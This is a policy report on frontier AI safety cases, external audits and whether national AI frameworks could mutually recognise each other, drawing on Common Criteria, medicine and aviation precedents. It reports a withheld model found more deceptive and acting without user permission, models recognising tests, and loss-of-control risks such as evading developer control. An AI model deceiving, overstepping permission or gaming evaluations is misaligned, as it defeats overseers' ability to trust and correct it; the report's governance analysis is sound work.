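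OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows Californian and European law. It covers models used outside the company and, for some risks, models used only by staff. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its older Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed that framework's thresholds. Rewriting a rule just as it begins to constrain a company invites suspicion, although OpenAI said its new safeguards were tougher.

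The following month, OpenAI proposed something much closer to the Venice procedure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

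The guidelines cover the training itself, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the measures:

- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on a task, and should track how often it recognises that it is in a test.
- They should attack their own sandboxes (sealed computing environments) to find gaps.
- They should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
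- A serious alert should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the run. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. The Venice signatories wanted this kind of accountability. But the reviewers are OpenAI's own staff, and the guidelines don't cover deployment.

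OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. As the invented example shows, an auditor would need to ask how often these layers fail together.

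Internal review can stop a release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to push ahead without the user's permission. This is good evidence that the tests affected the release decision, but weaker evidence about how OpenAI would treat a model that was dangerous but pleasant to use, because Altman said GPT-6.1 Astra wouldn't have been good for users anyway.

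### What auditors may see

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the groups may see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. OpenAI said the programme also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

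The non-profits METR and Redwood Research had already tried such an arrangement at OpenAI that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes its terms. The account of the later terms comes mostly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

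| | Staff | Systems and records | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | Enough access to verify the developer's claims | The same | Audits should provide transparency |
| METR and Redwood, 21 July to 11 August | Some technical staff | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's devices and with an escort on site | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
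| Apollo, four months | People OpenAI selects | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI may withhold some information | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, about six weeks | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

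Apollo's work is the closest to an audit of a safety case. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case for the red line on deception could have much the same structure.

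The assessors still have much less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which someone trying to report a hidden failure is unlikely to welcome. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

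OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. According to CNA, AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. This concern is real, but it is a better reason to require secure devices and confidentiality agreements than to let the company choose whom assessors interview.

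A larger gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. The assessments are useful research, but a regulator deciding whether to trust a safety case would also need to know that the company had switched on the safeguards described in it. After the summer pilot, OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

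Auditors need time to read a developer's records as much as they need access to them. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Whether safety can have a number

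The Venice text published by IDAIS defines a safety case as "a quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Gardels printed a version without those words in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, possibly an earlier draft, in which the developer demonstrates "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". Both versions involve probability, but only the first clearly requires a calculation.

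Supporters of numerical thresholds can argue that they are asking for ordinary engineering practice. Nuclear power and aviation use internationally recognised thresholds and standards, and CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* proposes the same for advanced AI. Without a number, a company or regulator can change what "acceptable" means whenever it likes. Numbers also make bad reasoning easier to find. In the invented safety case, the auditor could find the mistake because the company had multiplied three failure rates, which meant assuming they were independent. The auditor would have had no calculation to check if the company had claimed only "robust layered protections".

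Nobody thoroughly understands how frontier models work inside, so sceptics doubt that testing can show that a red line is respected. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is insufficient when very high confidence is needed, and that engineers must also have this understanding of the system.

The invented company would need to run about 300,000 trial attacks without a single success to be 95% confident, from testing alone, that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds. If one in 100,000 did succeed, the chance of seeing no successes in that many trials would be 0.99999^300,000, or about 5%. For one in a million, the company would need about 3 million trials. Software could run that many, but the result would be informative only if the trials resembled the attacks people will attempt next year. Even then, the model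 might recognise that it was being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common.

A long record of safe use would help, as it does with aircraft, but frontier models change too quickly for developers to build one. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, and the newer model had done worse on alignment tests. Two years of safe operation by one model would therefore be weak evidence of its successor's safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) makes the related point that engineering standards generally assume a high degree of control over a system. That assumption weakens as people hand over whole tasks they used to supervise, such as diagnosing patients.

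OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It has an interest in a lenient standard, but the evidence supports its doubt. A developer can produce defensible estimates for parts of a system, such as how often a filter lets a known type of attack through, but nobody has a defensible estimate of the chance that a frontier model in general use will cause a catastrophe.

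If states took the Venice definition literally, developers probably could not get approval for general use of any frontier model above the early-warning threshold. Russell made clear at the launch of the Global Call that he would accept that result, but most governments would not. They could instead accept a structured argument that uses measurements where possible and expert judgement elsewhere. They could also approve narrower uses, since the argument for a model that works offline for 50 vetted researchers needs far fewer assumptions than the argument for one that anybody can use.

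The developer has to show that its system "will not" cross a red line, but a safety case can at most support the claim that a crossing is very unlikely. Somebody therefore has to decide how much doubt is tolerable. When experts have to use their judgement because the evidence is incomplete, two competent panels could disagree about the same safety case, so even countries that share a red line could reach different decisions about the same model.

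## How mutual recognition works in other industries

Regulators in two countries can share a safety goal but test for it in different ways, in which case a manufacturer who sells in both has to pay for two examinations of the same product. Governments have tried to avoid this since the 1990s through mutual recognition agreements. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) counts more than 130 of them. Few governments report how well their agreements work, so the best evidence comes from a handful of well-documented cases.

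### What a country can recognise

Suppose a company makes an electric heater in country A and wants to sell it in country B. A's rules allow the casing to reach 70°C, but B's allow only 60°C.

Country B could accept test results from country A. If a laboratory in A measures a heater's casing at 58°C, officials in B would trust that figure without measuring again, but they would still decide for themselves whether the heater is safe.

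B could instead accept a certificate. An approved body in A examines the heater against B's limit and certifies that it complies, and B lets it in. The body in A now judges compliance as well as taking the measurement, but B still sets the limit. In most recognition agreements, the importing country likewise keeps its own safety requirements and accepts only that named foreign bodies are competent to apply them.

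The most ambitious option is for B to accept A's rule as equivalent to its own. A heater that reaches 68°C could then be sold in B, even though a factory in B could not legally make one for sale there.

Harmonisation removes the difference between the rules. If A and B both set the limit at 65°C, B no longer has to decide whether A's rule is good enough. B still has to decide whether to trust A's laboratories and certifiers, so countries with identical rules often need to recognise each other's test results and certificates too. Countries can also harmonise only the method of measurement, which makes results easier to compare but leaves each country free to choose its own limit.

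Countries rarely recognise each other's rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples for goods: the EU's internal market and an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Under the latter, goods that can legally be sold in one country can also be sold in the other, with exceptions that include medicines, hazardous substances, road vehicles and gas appliances. Australia and New Zealand have had a trade agreement since 1922 and let each other's citizens work freely, yet they don't rely on each other's rules for many of the products most likely to cause deaths.

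Recognising certificates saves relatively little money, because it removes only the cost of duplicate testing. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite an estimate that regulatory barriers add 21.5% to the cost of American goods sold in the EU and 25.4% to the cost of European goods sold in America. Duplicate testing probably accounts for only a few percentage points of each figure, because most of the cost comes from making products to two sets of rules.

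Recognition can also be one-sided. Japan considered mutual recognition agreements too expensive to set up and maintain, so for some products it approves particular foreign bodies on its own initiative. It had approved only seven when Correia de Brito and colleagues wrote. A country that does this avoids negotiations but gets no promise that other countries will accept its own results.

### What the WTO rules require

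The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* binds members when they regulate products. It covers both harmonisation and recognition, but its obligations on the two differ in strength.

| Article | Subject | Duty | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Harmonising rules | Members "shall use" relevant international standards as a basis | The standard would be ineffective or inappropriate |
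| 2.7 | Recognising rules | Members "shall give positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent | The foreign rules don't adequately fulfil the member's own objectives |
| 5.4 | Harmonising tests and certification | Members shall ensure that central government bodies use international guides | The guides are inappropriate, for example for reasons of national security |
| 6.1 | Recognising results | Members shall ensure acceptance "whenever possible" | The foreign procedures don't offer equivalent assurance |
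| 6.3 | Recognition agreements | None; members "are encouraged" to be willing to negotiate | Not needed |

The duty to harmonise is the firmest. In 2002, Peru won a case against the European Communities, which had allowed only one species to be called "sardines". An international standard allowed other species to use the name with a qualifier. The WTO (2014) notes in its guide to the agreement that this dispute was almost entirely about Article 2.4. It also accepts that one standard may not suit every country, because preferences and circumstances differ.

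Article 2.7 is much weaker, since a government can comply by seriously considering a foreign rule and then rejecting it. Article 6.1 comes closer to requiring recognition, but the importing country decides whether it is satisfied with the foreign procedures. It may first ask for evidence that the foreign assessors are competent and will remain so, and may accept results only from bodies that the exporting government has designated. The usual evidence of competence is accreditation, in which a specialised body checks a laboratory against an international standard.

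No article obliges a country to sign a recognition agreement. Article 6.3 encourages members "to be willing to enter into negotiations" but doesn't require even that.

Article 5.1.1 requires a country that recognises one partner's results to give suppliers from all members equally favourable access to its assessments in a "comparable situation". The country can probably still treat a partner with proven assessors differently from one whose assessors nobody has examined, but friendly relations alone would not justify different treatment.

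### How a security certificate crosses a border

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The United States, Canada and several European countries each had their own criteria for evaluating computer security, and in 1993 they started to merge them into a shared standard, the Common Criteria. The first recognition arrangement followed in 1998. A wider group signed the version published in May 2000 (Common Criteria, 2000), and the current text dates from 2014.

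The Common Criteria provide a shared vocabulary for a product's security functions and a scale of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, for how thoroughly evaluators have examined it. They don't prescribe how secure a product has to be, so a simple product at EAL4 may protect against fewer attacks than a sophisticated one at EAL2.

A Japanese company that wants to sell a firewall to a ministry in Cyprus, for example, first writes a security target, which describes the firewall, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. The company then hires a laboratory approved by Japan's certification body. The laboratory studies the design, tests the functions and tries to break in, and the certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate. The ministry in Cyprus can accept the certificate without paying for another evaluation. Avoiding repeat evaluations is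 the main purpose of mutual recognition agreements, according to *International recognition of IT security certificates*, a page from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

Cyprus does not need to inspect the Japanese certification body, because other members do. Before a country may issue recognised certificates, experts from existing issuers observe its certification body at work. A team from other member schemes then reviews the body roughly every five years. Without these checks, schemes would have an incentive to compete by being lenient, since a company can usually choose where to seek a certificate.

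If the laboratory examined the firewall to EAL4, Cyprus generally has to accept the result only up to EAL2. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* lists one important alternative, a certificate based on a collaborative protection profile, which is a set of requirements that experts from several countries have agreed for one type of product. In 2014 the members lowered the general cap from EAL4 to EAL2 and chose to write more detailed common requirements. A deeper evaluation depends more on the skill and judgement of the people doing it, so two laboratories are more likely to reach different conclusions.

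The ministry may also refuse the certificate, because members can decline recognition when it would conflict with their own law or when the product is meant to protect classified information. The arrangement is therefore least useful where a mistake would do the most harm, but governments probably would not have joined without these exceptions.

Even an accepted certificate covers only one version of the firewall in a particular configuration. If the company repairs a newly discovered flaw, the certificate does not cover the repaired version until the certification body has dealt with the change. In the meantime, the ministry may have to either use the flawed version or use one that is not certified.

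More than 30 countries take part in the Common Criteria arrangement. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *International Partners* distinguishes participants that issue certificates from those that only agree to accept them. India, the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea issue certificates. Cyprus joined in July 2025 as a country that only accepts them, according to its Digital Security Authority. Pakistan has the same status, so it has agreed to recognise certificates from India, at least for uses that don't touch on national security. China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but has not joined the arrangement. Its results may be comparable with members' results, but neither side has to accept the other's.

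European countries went further than the worldwide group. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* records that 11 of them signed their own recognition agreement, in force from March 1998. After about 25 years of recognising one another's schemes, EU members had enough in common to harmonise them, and the European Commission built a single EU certification scheme on the agreement's successor.

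### Medicine factories

The EU and the United States needed two attempts to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. In 1998, after four years of negotiation, they signed an agreement on six kinds of product. By 2016, only the parts on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another's signals) still worked. These two parts covered a fifth of the trade the agreement was supposed to help, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues. The part on medicines never came fully into operation, despite a long transition period with meetings and training seminars.

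The second attempt followed a 2012 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the authority to make such agreements, RAPS (2017) reports. Teams from both sides began by auditing each other's systems of supervision, starting in May 2014, according to *EU & US MRA Fully Operational*, a summary by the consultancy CAI.

 

The European Commission approved the FDA in June 2017, three months after the two sides agreed a new text. European authorities could rely on American inspections from 1 November that year. The FDA took longer because it assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately. EMA's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections* shows the FDA accepting countries in small groups until it reached 26. Slovakia was the last of the 28 to be accepted, and the agreement took full effect on 11 July 2019, 21 years after it was first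 signed.

The mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the United States on medicines is narrow. Each side relies on the other's factory inspections but decides for itself whether to approve a medicine. The EU no longer retests batches made and tested in the United States, but Fimea's *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019) notes that a qualified person still has to certify and release every batch. The two sides left vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma and veterinary medicines for later, according to GaBI Online's *US and EU sign milestone mutual recognition agreement*.

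In 1998, the governments signed first and then tried to establish whether their inspectors were equally good. The second agreement worked because the audits began before the signature and no country gained recognition until it had passed. The failed 1998 agreement may have helped too, since Correia de Brito and colleagues count what regulators learned about each other as a benefit even of agreements that never worked.

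### Aircraft

The EU and the United States signed an aviation safety agreement in June 2008 that took effect in May 2011. It covers the approval of aircraft designs and parts, among other things. The authority in the manufacturer's home country examines a new design in full. The other authority then does a shorter review, called validation, before issuing its own certificate. It concentrates on selected features and relies on the home authority for the rest.

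In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month. The aircraft had a new software function that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. This function contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how the function worked. Boeing's certification documents had not presented it as a complete system, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. EASA had therefore relied partly on Boeing when it relied on the FAA.

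EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did, and then insisted on reviewing the redesigned flight controls itself. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later with some conditions of its own. The agreement survived, but EASA now examines the safety-critical parts of American designs more closely. Common rules and decades of experience on both sides had not prevented the failure, because Europe could trust the FAA's competence and still not know how much of the certification work the FAA was doing itself.

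### Labels for connected devices

Singapore introduced a security label for connected home devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, in October 2020. The label has four levels. At levels 1 and 2, the developer declares that the device meets the requirements, while levels 3 and 4 also require tests by an approved laboratory.

Singapore reached a recognition agreement with Finland in October 2021, only a year after its own scheme began, and another with Germany in October 2022. It signed a third with South Korea in 2024, which took effect in January 2025. The Finnish, German and Singaporean schemes draw on the same European standard, whose basic rules include a ban on universal default passwords. The stakes are also low, because most of these labels are voluntary and a wrong one is unlikely to cause a disaster.

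The most useful feature is that Singapore matches foreign labels of different strength to different levels on its own scale. Finland's label involves outside testing, and Singapore treats it as equal to its level 3. Germany's relies mostly on the manufacturer's declaration, and Singapore treats it as equal to level 2. Singapore could therefore recognize both labels without persuading Germany to test more or pretending that the two meant the same thing.

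### When recognition holds

A common standard matters much more when a country accepts a foreign authority's own conclusion than when it accepts only foreign testing against its own rules. American and European rules for telecommunications equipment differ, but recognition works because European laboratories test products bound for America against American rules. In 2004, the EU and the United States agreed to accept each other's conclusions about marine equipment, for which both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

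Partners also have to keep checking each other's assessors after the agreement starts. The United States regularly asks for reassessments of the bodies that certify telecommunications equipment. The 737 MAX case suggests that these checks should cover who does the work, since an authority's formal procedures may look sound while the manufacturer makes many of the decisions.

A right to suspend recognition makes it less risky to agree to recognition. EASA could ground an aircraft that it had accepted largely because the FAA had certified it. But suspension only limits further harm, and it works only if regulators can find the product and stop people from using it.

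Partners don't need to be equally competent if they can limit recognition where their competence differs. Singapore does this with its levels, the Common Criteria members do it with their cap, and the FDA did it by accepting EU countries one at a time. Correia de Brito and colleagues find that recognition agreements are hardly possible, and that very few exist, where the danger is high and countries regulate heavily, as with chemicals and cars.

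Recognition is easier when the product changes slowly, because a certificate for last year's version is still relevant to the current one. Telecommunications equipment is a partial exception. It changes quickly, but specialists on both sides stay in regular contact, and international standards specify what to test. Recognition can therefore work for a fast-changing product as long as the tests are updated as it changes.

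Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Governments have no common standard for deciding whether a model respects a red line, and a model's successor may arrive within months and behave worse. Only some countries have an AI safety institute that can test the strongest models, and the institutes don't inspect one another as the Common Criteria schemes do. A right to suspend would work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The cap in the Common Criteria is perhaps the most discouraging precedent. Its members stopped recognising the deeper evaluations of ordinary IT products, and a safety case for a frontier model depends far more on assessors' judgement than those evaluations do.

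## How national AI safety frameworks could recognise one another

The Venice statement's single sentence on mutual recognition leaves open whether a state should accept another state's test results, its certificates or its rules. France, for example, would give up very little by accepting a British laboratory's scores, but accepting Britain's conclusion that a model is safe enough would let British officials decide how much risk French people bear.

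The sentence also leaves open who would check that a partner's assessors are competent. Elsewhere in the statement, IDAIS proposes an international body through which national AI safety authorities would develop and audit safety regulations together. The body would also ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. It could inspect assessors much as the Common Criteria members inspect one another's schemes, but the signatories didn't propose this role for it.

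### The frameworks in late 2026

| Framework | Covered models | Risks named | Evidence required | Who checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Company safety policy, internal and external evaluations, a report on each model | European AI Office | Act binding, code voluntary |
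| California, Senate Bill 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million | Help with the same four kinds of weapon; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Published company safety policy, transparency reports, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General can seek penalties | Binding |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | Public services able to influence opinion | Mostly illegal or harmful content | Security assessment, filing of the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding |
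| China, AI Safety Governance Framework | AI in general | A long list that includes weapons and loss of control | None | Nobody | Guidance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Frontier models | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, self-copying, deception and others | Tests against yellow and red lines | The developer | Voluntary |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Above 10^26 operations | Safety risks in general | The developer's own risk assessment | Ministry of Science and ICT | Binding |
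| United Kingdom | Models that developers submit | Mainly cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | None | AI Security Institute | Voluntary |

The EU's framework is the most detailed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what its signatories must do, such as evaluating a model before putting it on the market and reporting to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, developers can rely on the code to meet the AI Act's duties, though following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

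The computing thresholds already cause a mismatch between the EU and California. A developer whose model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would normally have to evaluate it for the EU but would not have to comply with California's law. California would then have no findings to share with European officials.

The EU and California rules address much the same disasters but describe them differently. Under the European code, the test for weapons is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the harm they could do. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), it is whether a model could give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, and so contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A trial that compares novices with and without the model suits the European test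 well. The Californian test depends more on the quality of the model's advice, although the law excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere.

The European and Californian categories for loss of control also differ. The European category includes self-copying, self-improvement, deception and power seeking, so it covers the subjects of three of the five Beijing red lines. California's category covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

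The two frameworks also produce different kinds of conclusion. Under the European code, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has written and justified itself, and the AI Office supervises. A country that accepted this conclusion would also be accepting the developer's criteria. California doesn't approve models. A developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and may release the model the same day, so a foreign government would have no state decision to recognise.

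New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A foreign regulator could find an auditor's report useful, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could stop commissioning one.

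China's binding rules mostly concern what chatbots say, for example about politics or ethnic groups. A company that offers the public a chatbot has to file its algorithm and pass a security assessment that concentrates on such content. European officials would therefore learn little from a completed filing about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control but doesn't require developers to prove anything. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is much closer to the Venice design. A British evaluator could understand results produced under it, although they have no legal standing in China.

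South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with developers' consent. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, and Singapore uses voluntary guidance and testing tools.

### Recognition clauses already in law

The AI Act contains a recognition clause, which the European Commission's *Article 39* gives as it stood after the July 2026 amendments. If the EU has an agreement with a foreign country, that country's assessment bodies "may be authorised to carry out the activities of notified bodies", the organisations that certify products under EU law. The foreign bodies must meet the EU's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

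Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, and the AI Office supervises their developers directly, without notified bodies. Article 39 therefore almost certainly doesn't apply to frontier models. A Canadian body might one day certify an emotion-recognition system built on a frontier model, but not the model itself.

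Article 39 of the EU AI Act has little practical effect yet, even for high-risk systems. The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. But an explanatory recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, already directs the Commission to "pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements with third countries", and refers to the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade.

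For frontier models, the code of practice leaves more room for foreign evidence than the Act does. Unless a new model is about as safe as an existing one, its developer has to look for qualified independent evaluators. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, secure procedures and a promise to protect commercial secrets. None of these conditions concerns where the evaluator is based. Samwald and colleagues add that developers may be able to rely on international standards that cover the code's provisions. A developer could therefore submit a Japanese evaluator's findings in Brussels without any treaty. The recognition would be one-sided, but the developer would avoid a second test.

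California's clause covers much less, but it is a good model of how recognition could work. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's own. A developer can declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and California then treats the developer as complying. The federal rule doesn't have to require a report to California. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's law. If the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, the Office must withdraw the designation.

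A federal guideline with no legal force of its own would therefore be binding in California on any developer that had chosen to follow it. The clause applies only to incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish their safety policies and risk summaries. It also applies only to federal rules, so a British or Korean rule can't qualify, however strict it is, but legislators could copy the design for foreign rules. The design includes a test of equivalence, enforcement at home and a duty to end recognition when the other side's standards fall, all of which the Venice sentence lacks.

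Some governments have also published mappings, which set out the requirements of two frameworks side by side. A mapping can show where acceptance might be possible, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept anything. The United States and Singapore published one in October 2023, covering an American framework for managing AI risk and a Singaporean one for testing. Japan is working on another with Southeast Asian countries, in particular Singapore. This one compares their regional framework with the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process, a G7 initiative with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Yoichi Iida, a Japanese adviser, said in July 2026 that the two frameworks had far more in common than gaps, and that social and cultural differences explained many of the gaps.

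Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, was less encouraging at the same session. His company had tried to produce such mappings with AI, but the results were unreliable below the level of general intentions. For example, he said, transparency under an ISO standard means that a model has to be explainable, while under the EU's Act it means that the provider can produce logs and other evidence. A table with both requirements in the row "transparency" would show a match that doesn't exist. Ahmed concluded that a mapping has to compare individual controls. The European and Californian clauses on weapons support his conclusion, since both would go in a row called "biological weapons" but need different evidence.

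### What the AI safety institutes have agreed

Ten AI safety institutes and similar offices have been working on common tests since November 2024, first as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member, so the network can't provide recognition between the two countries that most of the Venice discussion was about.

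Members have tested models together three times, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Two of these exercises included tests in several languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages, but human experts then found errors in them. This is a problem for recognition because a foreign regulator who saw only the scores would have had little reason to doubt them.

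The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute names participants from every member except the United States, nine in all.

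In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement on evaluation. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the test conditions to the purpose, which may be a model's best performance or its everyday performance
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
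- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and use realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

NIST, the US standards agency, also published the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States accepts these principles even though it didn't take part in the third exercise.

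The members left five questions open: whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what evaluators with limited resources should test first, how much they should disclose, how flexible their report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. A regulator in another country would particularly need answers on harm and disclosure. Without them, it may receive a score and have no way to tell how dangerous the model is or whether the test was sound.

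More detailed guidance followed at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agreeing on methods should make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), separates how evaluators grade a model's answers from how they obtain them. Grading should always follow the same criteria, but the prompts may differ, because a prompt that works badly with a particular model reveals little about what the model can do. If Canada and Japan test a model with different prompts, they may both follow the guidance and still report different scores. The members therefore want evaluators to record every change they make to the prompts and its effect.

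The guidance covers only automated tests of models, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out most of the methods that bear on the red lines:

| Red line | Method most relevant to it | In the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Trials of how much a model helps people | No |
| Cyberattacks | Tests of AI agents | No, though many of its practices also apply to agents |
| Self-copying and self-improvement | Tests of AI agents | The same |
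| Power seeking | Tests of what a model tends to do | No |
| Deception | Tests of what a model tends to do | No |

It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and, perhaps most important for recognition, the interpretation of results. Starting with automated tests was reasonable, since they are cheap and new evaluators are likely to run them first. The members plan to focus on agents next.

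### One evaluation, three jurisdictions

A hypothetical case shows how widely a test result could be used across jurisdictions under the present rules. An American developer hires a British evaluator to find out whether its new model helps untrained people plan the production of a dangerous virus. The evaluator gives 60 people the model and another 60 only the internet, and experts grade the plans. Eighteen people in the first group write a feasible plan, compared with nine in the second. The developer wants to use this study in France, where the EU's rules apply, and in California.

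A regulator can recognise the method behind an evaluation done in another country. The European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and testers who are as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the likely attackers. An official can check all of this from a written protocol. If the British evaluator had tested only the public version of the model, which refuses many questions, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for more work. California sets no such conditions, but it requires the developer to publish a summary of its assessment and the results, and to say how far outsiders were involved.

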